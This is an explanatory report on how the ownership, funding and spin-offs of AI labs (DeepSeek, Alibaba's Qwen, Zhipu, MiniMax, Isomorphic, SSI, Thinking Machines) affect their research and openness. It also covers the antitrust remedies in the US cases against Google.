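Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, uses computer models to choose its investments. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the fund spent about 200 million yuan on its first AI supercomputer, which had 1,100 GPUs, and 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips and that he had bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about AI.

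Liang began buying chips by the thousand in 2021, before the US restricted their export to China. One of his business partners recalled thinking that only giants like Alibaba could do what he was planning, Fortune (2025) reports. As High-Flyer's majority owner, Liang could go ahead anyway. This was probably the main benefit of his ownership for DeepSeek, because a lab that raised the same money two years later could not have legally bought the same chips.

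High-Flyer earns fees for managing other people's money. It oversaw more than 70 billion yuan in 2025 and returned an average of 56.6%, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom*. An investment director at another firm estimated that High-Flyer earned more than $700 million in revenue, assuming fees of 1% of assets and 20% of gains.

On those terms, a 10-billion-yuan fund pays its manager 1.1 billion yuan if it gains 50%, but only about 100 million if it loses 20%. A lab that depends on these fees could therefore lose most of its income in a bad year. In July 2026 all nine of the High-Flyer products with published results fell by more than 20%, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026), though DeepSeek had other funding by then.

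When Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023, High-Flyer paid for its research and lent it staff. He had talked to venture capitalists but found that they wanted products quickly so that they could eventually sell their stakes. A year later he said he had no plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, adding that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

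Researchers had a lot of freedom under this arrangement. In 2024, DeepSeek's V2 model used a new version of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate words to one another. This version cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. The idea came from a young researcher's personal interest, and DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. Most other Chinese labs were copying the design of Meta's Llama at the time. But the freedom came without a formal commitment to safety. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity about AGI but not safety.

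### Why Liang let investors in

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The amounts in the table come from 虎嗅网. The voting terms come from a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* summarises that report.

| Investor | Billion yuan | Votes |
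|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Yes |
| Tencent (internet company) | 10 | None |
| CATL (battery maker) | 5 | None |
| NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital, Monolith | 3 each | None |
| Loyal Valley Capital, Shixiang Capital | 1.5 each | None |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (state-backed) | 0.98 | Yes |

The companies and private funds invested in a partnership that Liang manages, which holds the shares, instead of buying shares in DeepSeek directly. They also agreed not to sell for five years. Liang had already raised his direct stake in DeepSeek from 1% to 34% in April, while another partnership under his control held the remaining 66%, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*.

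Amazon and Google accepted similar terms at Anthropic, where they have no votes either. DeepSeek's investors have less freedom, though, because of the five-year lock-up. Even so, Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that investors offered more than 100 billion yuan for a round half that size.

CIW argues that Liang could set such strict terms because DeepSeek did not need the money to survive, and that he raised it to keep his researchers. Several had left, including Luo Fuli for Xiaomi and Guo Daya for ByteDance. A private company with no outside investors has no agreed share price, so its employees cannot tell what their stock is worth or easily compare it with a rival's offer. The round gave DeepSeek's shares a price, but it did not stop investors from competing for its researchers, since a third had reportedly gone to Tencent, one of the investors.

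DeepSeek wanted the money for computing capacity as well as employee benefits, according to Reuters sources cited in ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). At an online meeting with investors in May, Liang said DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan. He thought the training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. Their account relies on a leaked transcript that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed as genuine.

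DeepSeek raised about 105 billion yuan more in October. The investors in that round hold 17.3% of the company through a partnership, according to registry data in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. First-round outside investors had contributed 31 billion yuan at a valuation of roughly 350 billion, which would have bought them about 9%, or a little over 7% after the second round. Outside investors therefore own about a quarter of DeepSeek. DeepSeek has not disclosed whether the October investors received votes, but they could not outvote Liang even if they did.

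### What Liang has done with his control

Liang has said that DeepSeek charges less than it could. It sets its API price to recover the cost of the machines running its models in ten months. He believes customers would use almost as much if the price doubled. If DeepSeek had $1 billion of annual sales and doubling the price reduced usage by 10%, its sales would rise to $1.8 billion. Shareholders with votes would probably question the lower price.

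DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to keep its prices low, because other companies can sell access to its open-weight models. Liang told investors that these companies have higher running costs than DeepSeek and cannot make a profit at its prices. If he charged far more, they could undercut him. Low prices therefore make it easier for DeepSeek to keep its models open, and Liang expects to do so with the most advanced ones, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

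Liang has also kept the lab's research narrow. DeepSeek does not work on video generation or 3D models because he thinks they have little to do with intelligence. It concentrates on coding agents and on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from its work after training. In the translation published by Momentum Works, Liang said this kind of exploratory research "needs very few" chips and depends mostly on ideas. Andrew Dai, by contrast, left Google DeepMind because he could not get enough chips for his project. Liang was describing early-stage research, though, and a promising idea would eventually need a large training run.

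Liang's freedom has limits. Asked how he would balance research with the demands of the stock market, he said he wanted both, and that DeepSeek has to survive as a company. It is preparing for a Shanghai listing early in 2027. It has hired a chief financial officer, and its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in September, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. 虎嗅网 describes the fundraising as the end of Liang's old principles of no financing, no listing and no commercialisation. That overstates the effect on his research, because neither DeepSeek's aims nor its policy on weights has visibly changed.

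### Qwen inside a cloud company

Alibaba has far more computing capacity than a start-up could build, and some of it runs on chips the company designed. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, wants it to have 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba's chipmaking unit, T-Head, has filed to list in Hong Kong. The Qwen team's parent is much like Google DeepMind's, and the team may also have to compete with cloud customers for the parent's chips.

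The cloud business also gives Alibaba a reason to be selective about which models it releases openly. Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. But when Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026, it kept the weights private, so customers can use the model only through Alibaba's own services. It promised to release smaller Qwen4 models soon. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reports that the company had done the same with Qwen3-Max in September 2025. The Qwen4-Max decision was therefore not a sudden change of policy like Meta's with Muse Spark.

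A developer who downloads a small Qwen model pays Alibaba nothing, but may get used to Qwen models and later rent the flagship, Qwen4-Max, from Alibaba's cloud. If Alibaba released the flagship too, the developer could run it on a competitor's cloud. Liang's argument that DeepSeek loses nothing by releasing its weights is less convincing when applied to Alibaba, because other large cloud companies could probably run Qwen4-Max about as cheaply as Alibaba does.

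Safety may be another reason to keep the weights private. Alibaba removed material on offensive hacking from Qwen4-Max's training data and added protections against its use for biological and chemical weapons, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Such safeguards are easier to enforce if the weights aren't released.

Moonshot took similar precautions against hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro yet released the weights, which makes this explanation less persuasive. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that in Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on a coding benchmark and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.5. The models may differ more in their ability to do harm, but if they are about equally dangerous, Alibaba's commercial interests explain the companies' different release decisions better than its caution does.

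### Zhipu and MiniMax on the stock market

Zhipu and MiniMax were the first of these labs to list. In December 2025, Zhipu was seeking $560 million at a valuation of about $6.6 billion, with trading due to start on 8 January. MiniMax was seeking up to $539 million at about $4 billion (The Decoder, *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets*). By mid-June 2026, Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

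The rise in Zhipu's share price made capital much cheaper. Zhipu had to sell about 8.5% of the company to raise $560 million at the listing price. In June, it could have raised the same sum by selling 0.6%. The founders and early investors could therefore fund a much larger lab while giving up very little ownership. But a listing alone does not make capital this cheap, since two labs that listed at about the same time had very different results. Private investors had also valued Moonshot at $30 billion, more than MiniMax's stock market value.

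Listed labs can lose this advantage quickly. Shares of both companies fell in September after DeepSeek released a cheap new model, V4.1 Flash, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. A lower share price makes the next round of chips more expensive to finance and reduces the value of employees' stock. Because DeepSeek is private, it could cut its prices without its own valuation changing the same day.

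Liang thinks commercial pressure also affects his rivals' openness. He told investors that DeepSeek releases its weights because it wants to, while Zhipu seems to do so because it has to. He is not a neutral judge of a competitor, but if he is right, the example weakens the case for a link between ownership and openness, because two labs with different owners and motives both released their weights.

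MiniMax does a broader range of research than DeepSeek. It runs a video generator, Hailuo, over which Disney and Warner sued it for copyright infringement. Its new shareholders did not cause this broader range, because MiniMax was already selling video generation before it listed.

### The state as a shareholder

The National AI Industry Investment Fund was the only outside investor in DeepSeek's first round to receive voting rights. CIW concludes that companies dealing with DeepSeek are really dealing with Liang and Beijing. But based on the reported figures, the fund bought less than 0.3% of the company, so it cannot block decisions unless it also negotiated a veto.

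State-owned companies invested much more in October. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the round, according to Yicai Global, or roughly 8 billion yuan apiece. Together they invested about 16 times as much as the AI fund had, but this gives them a combined stake of less than 3% in DeepSeek. Citic is also advising DeepSeek on its listing, so it has a financial interest in the listing as both an investor and an adviser.

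The government has stronger powers as a regulator than as a shareholder. It can review foreign takeovers and stop a company from listing in Shanghai, whatever stake the government owns. It also appears to want the labs to succeed. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI* cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing has begun to treat DeepSeek and other leading developers as national assets to nurture, protect and eventually turn into exporters, as it once did with steel mills and shipyards. That policy would favour cheap models sold around the world, which Liang says he wants anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the state has influenced DeepSeek or simply agrees with it.

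Liang told investors in May that the government "won't give me a single cent". The state fund invested the following month, but it received shares in return. DeepSeek had become famous before it had any reported state shareholder.

### What ownership can change when chips are scarce

Export controls can hide the effect of having a rich or patient owner. Suppose one lab's owner would pay for 100,000 advanced chips and another's would pay for 30,000, but neither can obtain more than 20,000. The labs will train models of about the same size, despite the difference in what their owners would pay. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business's *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* similarly argued that DeepSeek has no reason to match American budgets if it cannot buy the hardware.

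The controls affect some labs more than others, however. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the controls began, and Alibaba can design its own chips. DeepSeek still uses Nvidia chips for its most complex training but is moving more of the work to Huawei's. Washington has also considered adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist, which could hurt the lab further, but has so far held off.

A shortage of chips seems to have pushed all the labs towards efficiency. Alibaba said that the average cost of a task on its own office-work benchmark fell from $4.43 with its previous flagship to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. According to Futu, MiniMax promoted its M2.5 model by saying that it could run continuously for an hour for $1. These examples suggest that Liang is wrong to claim that ordinary commercial companies have little reason to make their models cheap to run because they would earn less. A huge parent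 company and a listed start-up have pursued the same goal as he has, probably because they face the same shortage and have to compete with his prices.

Ownership may matter more for whether a lab releases its weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the weights of their leading models, while Alibaba, the only one of the three with a large cloud business, has not. This fits the commercial explanation that a cloud business gives a lab a reason to keep its weights closed, but three labs are too few to establish it.

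DeepSeek's planned listing could provide better evidence, because its shareholders would change while its founder and country stayed the same. If it then raised its prices or started keeping its best models private, and Moonshot and Zhipu did not, the new shareholders would be a likely cause. If all three did so at once, tighter chip supplies or a change in state policy would be at least as plausible.

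## Spin-offs and deals that hire a lab's staff

People and technology can move to a new owner even if nobody buys the lab. Some researchers leave with their employer's support and money, some leave to start a competitor, and some join a large company that hires most of their start-up's staff at once. DeepSeek let investors in partly to stop rivals from hiring away its researchers.

### Isomorphic Labs and the rights to AlphaFold

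Hassabis launched Isomorphic Labs in November 2021 to turn AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, into a drug business, and is still its chief executive. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that it had no outside investors until March 2025, when Thrive Capital led a $600 million round. It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, the largest private fundraising in biotechnology history, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*.

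Isomorphic is still not independent after raising this money, and BioSpace calls Alphabet its parent company. NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* cites Bloomberg's valuation of roughly $50 billion for the November round, so the investors in that round, including Alphabet, bought about a tenth of the company. An owner that starts with all the shares and sells outsiders a tenth of the company in each of six rounds still holds 53%. Alphabet can therefore share the cost of developing drugs with other investors for a long time before it risks losing control.

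Isomorphic also keeps access to Google's computing. In November, after Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia made some AI companies nervous about chip supply, Hassabis said that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines" and that being close to Google's cloud was an advantage.

The spin-off affected what DeepMind shared with other scientists. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, but it initially withheld the code for AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic and announced in May 2024. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins interact with potential drugs. Outside researchers could use it only through a server, for non-commercial work. They were limited to ten predictions a day and could not make predictions about potential drugs. The Decoder (2024) reports that Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, said the lab had to balance access against "not compromising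 Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". After scientists criticised the restrictions, DeepMind released the code that November, but only for non-commercial use.

Kohli's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a commercial interest changed a lab's publishing. Outside investors cannot have been the reason for the restriction, because Isomorphic had none for another ten months. The same restriction might have followed if DeepMind had started a drug business in-house.

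Isomorphic has been more secretive about its own system, IsoDDE. IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in one benchmark, according to *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026). The company published a 27-page report in February 2026 that gave little idea of how to reproduce the result. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, said in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

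The secrecy may delay other scientists rather than stop them. Open alternatives now roughly match AlphaFold 3, and Gabriele Corso, who helped develop one of them, thinks researchers can make many more improvements with data already available. Isomorphic can reply that drug trials are expensive and investors would not pay for them if competitors could copy its methods. It has yet to show that the secrecy was worthwhile for patients. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he expected the first clinical trials by the end of the year, but in November he declined to give a new date.

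### What Discovery Loop had to buy

Discovery Loop is less closely tied to Google. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le announced it on 5 August 2026, the day Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation that aims to automate research by having AI propose an experiment, run it, judge the result and use what it learned to choose the next one. The company is starting with machine learning, so it can use its systems to improve themselves before selling them.

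The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led Discovery Loop's first funding round, and Alphabet took part as a founding investor. The round closed in December at $1.2 billion, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* reports that the company had sought money at a valuation of about $10 billion and, a few weeks later, at $50 billion. To raise $1.2 billion, the existing owners would give up 12% of the company at the lower valuation and 2.4% at the higher one.

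The founders kept their knowledge and working relationships, which go back 14 to 30 years. They also kept a connection to Google's research, since Pichai said the two companies would collaborate on a framework for machine-learning systems. But they had to replace much of what Google had provided. In its first days, the team built its own system for tracking changes to code, a file system spread over many machines, and a scheduler to divide work among its servers. Dean and Ghemawat had built some of Google's basic infrastructure, so they were better prepared for this than most founders.

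They also need computing power. Google will supply it for at least the first year, GeekWire reports, while the start-up's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2026), describe a "long-term partnership". $1.2 billion would rent about 26,000 chips for a year at the roughly $3,850 a month per chip that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, leaving nothing for Discovery Loop's 43 staff. Anthropic rents more than ten times as many chips from SpaceX alone. Discovery Loop may run thousands of small experiments on that budget, but it would struggle to train a model that competes with Gemini.

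Dean has said he and his co-founders "might make decisions that are not in the company's financial interest" for the good of society. PBC status allows this, but shareholders with enough votes could replace the directors, and Discovery Loop will probably have to sell many more shares if its experiments succeed.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Researchers who leave without their employer's support can sometimes raise even more. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, and promised that the lab would build only one product, a safe superintelligence. He said this would protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave SSI $1 billion within four months. Its total funding had reached $8 billion by October 2026, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why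 are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

SSI first relied mainly on chips from Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, was an investor. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI made an agreement with Nvidia in July 2026, which the companies said would increase SSI's computing capacity tenfold. Alphabet's stake had not tied SSI to Google's chips the way Microsoft's contract once tied OpenAI to Azure.

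Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested in SSI only after getting "rare access" to research that SSI keeps secret. SSI had shown the public nothing in two years, not even a demonstration, so other researchers cannot judge whether Sutskever has used his freedom well or whether SSI's work is any safer than OpenAI's.

Sutskever argues that AI has moved from an age of scaling to an age of research, in which new ideas matter more than extra chips. But he also said that SSI now had research worth scaling up and that he needed a large Nvidia computer to do it. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product might be close, but no launch seems to have followed.

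Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She promised to publish papers and code often and to build AI that people could adapt to their own needs. The lab raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation. It then sought funding at a $50 billion valuation, but those talks had collapsed by January 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia estuda aporte de US$ 2,5 bilhões na Thinking Machines* (2026).

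Murati's lab moved into products sooner than Sutskever's. Customers use its first product, Tinker, to adapt AI models with their own data. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model, and the lab charges customers for the computing they use. The lab shares its work while selling products, and customers who want to adapt a model may prefer one whose weights they can see.

In March 2026 Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines Lab, which agreed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, with the first due early in 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab (2026)). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The lab could not buy that much capacity outright, since in September investors were considering valuing the whole company at about $40 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina (2026))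 reports that the lab was then in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. If Nvidia put in $2.5 billion and the lab spent it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would get the cash back as sales and keep its shares in the lab.

Mira Murati's lab was still preparing a $5 billion funding round in November, and a third of its team had left, some for Meta (Стаценко, 2026, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). Meta had also hired SSI's first chief executive, Daniel Gross.

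### Who can afford to leave, and who is allowed to

Labs usually pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over about four years. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly, and the lab's value triples in the first year. Her unvested shares are then worth $9 million, and she loses them if she leaves. If the lab's value halves instead, she gives up only $1.5 million by leaving. Unvested shares therefore do the most to keep staff at labs that are doing well, and competitors can hire more easily from a struggling lab when it most needs its staff.

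Vested shares can also keep people from leaving a private company. A researcher with stock options may have only about 90 days after resigning to buy the shares, and may owe tax on them before she can sell any. A tender offer, in which a company arranges for investors to buy its employees' shares, reduces this problem. OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. Such a sale can help a lab keep people who would otherwise leave to get cash, but it also gives others enough money to quit and start a company.

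Equity can also restrict what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back departing employees' vested equity unless they agreed never to criticise the company. A researcher who resigned over safety concerns could have had to give up millions of dollars to keep the right to explain why. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

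A non-compete agreement bars someone from working for a competitor for a period after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google DeepMind are based, has long refused to enforce these agreements against ordinary employees, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. The main exception is that the buyer of a business can bar the owners who sold it from starting a competing one. English courts may enforce non-competes they consider reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used terms of up to a year for some staff in London. A researcher's chances of joining a rival can therefore depend heavily on which of a lab's offices they work in.

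Employees in California still cannot take code or confidential documents with them. The law protects trade secrets, but it can be hard to separate a secret from general experience. An engineer who knows that a training method failed at one lab will probably not try it at the next, even if she never mentions it to her new colleagues.

### How Microsoft and Google hired start-ups' researchers

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI that August. The sums in the table come from press reports at the time.

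| | Microsoft and Inflection | Google and Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Technology | Non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models | Non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology |
| Payment | About $650 million, including some $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring | About $2.7 billion |
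| Investors' return | Reportedly 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | About 2.5 times the share price of the 2023 funding round |
| What remained | A company selling AI services to businesses | A chatbot company, owned largely by its remaining staff |

The buyer first agrees terms with the start-up's leaders and offers jobs to the people it wants. It then pays for a licence to the start-up's technology, and the start-up passes much of that money on to its investors, for instance by buying back their shares. The start-up keeps its name, its customers and the right to use the technology, but loses most of the people who could improve it.

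Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so Microsoft's fee alone could not have repaid all its investors. If the reported returns are right, either some of the money came from Inflection's unspent cash or some investors did not receive those returns. Microsoft also paid for a promise not to sue, which shows that Californian law had not removed all the risk of hiring almost an entire company. Inflection could still have made claims over trade secrets, or over executives who recruited their colleagues while they owed duties to the company.

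Buyers had several reasons to prefer this kind of deal to a merger. A merger normally needs a vote of the start-up's shareholders, and a large one in the United States also requires a filing with regulators and a waiting period. The buyer also takes on the start-up's debts, lawsuits and unwanted products. Google had no obvious use for Character.AI's app of role-playing chatbots, but it wanted Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind modern language models. Even so, families who sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers also sued Google, and regulators have examined whether such deals should count as mergers.

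Employees can do worse in these deals than in a merger. The buyer can replace the unvested shares of the people it hires, but it owes nothing to those it doesn't. When Google hired the leaders of the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025, many of Windsurf's recent hires reportedly stood to receive nothing until another company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business.

Neither start-up stayed at the frontier after its deal. Inflection's new management stopped trying to build the most capable models, and Character.AI relied more on other companies' models. The deals may not have been the original cause, since both start-ups' training costs were already rising faster than their income. Without the deals, the founders might still have abandoned frontier research or sold the companies outright.

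The hired researchers got more computing power, but not always more freedom. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI kept Suleyman's team from openly pursuing its most ambitious plans until October 2025. Shazeer had left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot he had built. He returned as one of Gemini's leaders, with far more chips than Character.AI could afford, but left for OpenAI less than two years later. Google kept the licence from the $2.7 billion deal that had brought him back, along with whatever he had contributed to Gemini.

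### Do researchers escape the large companies?

The case for these exits is that founders can use new companies to study things they could not pursue inside a large lab. Anna Goldie, for example, gained control over her own computing by leaving Google DeepMind. Singh cites figures from The Economist showing that fewer than 35% of 29 AI labs founded over two years had released a commercial product, so investors had evidently been willing to wait.

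Greater freedom has not reliably produced more open research. Slightly more than half of the 29 labs had published any code, and that code was often just a demonstration. SSI and Isomorphic both keep their main results secret, although SSI depends on private investors and Isomorphic belongs largely to Alphabet.

The counterargument is that researchers who leave a large company then take its money or rent its computers. Alphabet has invested in Isomorphic, Discovery Loop, SSI and Anthropic. The 29 new labs together raised $23 billion, less than half of what Alphabet spent on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so they cannot build data centres on that scale. Licence-and-hire deals return researchers to the large companies even more directly.

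Still, a supplier with a small stake has less power over a lab than a parent company does. Google could pause a project inside Google DeepMind to free chips for Gemini, but it could not order SSI to drop one. SSI also found another supplier when it wanted more computing. A start-up's ability to switch depends on competition between suppliers. If Google and Nvidia both ran short of chips, a start-up without a supply contract might have to wait behind much larger customers.

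A new lab's dependence on its suppliers also changes as its research progresses. A few dozen people testing early ideas on a modest number of chips probably have more freedom than they would in a large company. SSI needed far more computing power after two years, and Thinking Machines did after one. Both turned to Nvidia for the money as well as the chips.

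## Separation ordered by courts and regulators

Only a public authority can force an unwilling owner to give up a lab. Antitrust courts can order a company to sell a business, merger regulators can block or undo a purchase, and governments can reject foreign owners on security grounds. State attorneys general also have some power over OpenAI because of its charitable assets. None of these authorities has yet separated a frontier lab from its owner. The closest case is Manus, an AI agent start-up that Meta bought in 2025 and gave up in 2026 on China's orders.

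### Google's stake in Anthropic

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. That November the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and a group of states asked him to make Google sell its AI investments and to ban it from investing in "any company that controls a search access point or an AI product", according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). They saw AI companies as potential rivals to Google's search engine and thought Google could protect its monopoly by owning parts of them. The proposal applied to stakes in other companies, such as Anthropic, and would have left Google DeepMind inside Alphabet.

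Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that a "forced, expedited sale" of Google's stake could lower Anthropic's market value and make it harder to raise money, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. For example, if investors had $4 billion to put into Anthropic that year and Google had to sell them $3 billion of its Anthropic shares, Anthropic could have raised only $1 billion by issuing new shares. According to techpartner.news' *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*, Anthropic also argued that without Google's investments, only the largest technology companies would dominate frontier AI.

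A slower sale might have done little harm. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic to repay creditors. The sale took several months and brought in about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic went on raising money.

The DOJ dropped its proposal for a forced sale in March 2025. It wrote in its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that evidence gathered since November pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". Mintz connects the decision with the hands-off approach to AI of the Trump administration, which had taken office in January. The DOJ still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of Google's AI deals instead. Perlman (2025) reports in *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* that Anthropic had concerns about the notice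 proposal too, but Mehta refused to let it take part in the remedies phase.

In September 2025 Mehta also rejected the notice requirement, because Google's illegal conduct had not involved any acquisition or joint venture (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). This mattered because the existing rule, which required companies to notify US regulators before deals worth more than $126.4 million, did not cover nonvoting shares such as Google's in Anthropic. The DOJ's proposal would have covered "any interest" in an AI company.

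Mehta did impose some rules that affect AI. For six years Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, though it can still pay companies to install the app. Google must also share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which could help AI companies whose chatbots need up-to-date information from the web.

These rules have been slow to take effect. In October 2026, nearly a year after his final orders, Mehta was worried that the data-sharing measures were still not ready (Koenig (2026), *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The case is also on appeal, and the government has asked the appeals court to consider banning Google's payments for default status (Perlman (2026), *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Academics, advocacy groups and several of Google's rivals also want stronger remedies, because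 they think the present ones leave Google able to dominate AI as well as search (Koenig (2026), *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman (2026), *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The court is unlikely to revive the forced sale of AI investments, because the government abandoned that request before the remedies trial.

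### The legal test for a divestiture

The DOJ asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he refused. He applied the test for divestiture from the 2001 Microsoft antitrust case, which requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. The government needs stronger evidence of that connection than it needs to show that the company broke the law. It does not have to prove that the monopoly would have ended without the conduct, since nobody can reconstruct how the market would have developed.

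Chrome's default setting accounts for about 20% of US searches, and the government's expert estimated that selling the browser would move 7% of the market to Google's rivals. Mehta still found that Google owed too much of its position to lawful advantages, such as the quality of its search engine, to justify a sale. He added that Google's ownership of Chrome was not itself illegal, and that more than 80% of the browser's users live outside the United States, while the case covered only the US market. Chrome also depends on Google for security, data storage and much of its engineering, so he expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

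Mehta noted that courts have traditionally ordered divestitures when a company built its monopoly by buying others. A second case against Google, over advertising technology, seemed to fit that pattern better because Google's tools for selling advertising space on websites came from buying DoubleClick in 2008 and Admeld in 2011. But in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, AdX. She applied the same test and had not found the purchases themselves illegal, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. The government had argued that nobody could trust Google to run the exchange fairly. She wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a divestiture, as quoted in National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*.

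*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. The European Commission has taken a harder line than Brinkema. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission said only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct. The critics have a good argument that a company that keeps both businesses still gains by favouring its own, so someone has to watch it for as long as the rules last, whereas a sale removes the motive. The delays in the search case support this argument, although a sale of Chrome might have taken just as long.

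### Merger law and partnerships

US regulators can challenge a particular purchase without proving a monopoly. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. It can apply to minority stakes and to old deals. In 1961 the Supreme Court ordered the chemical company DuPont to give up its 23% of General Motors, most of which it had bought more than 40 years earlier.

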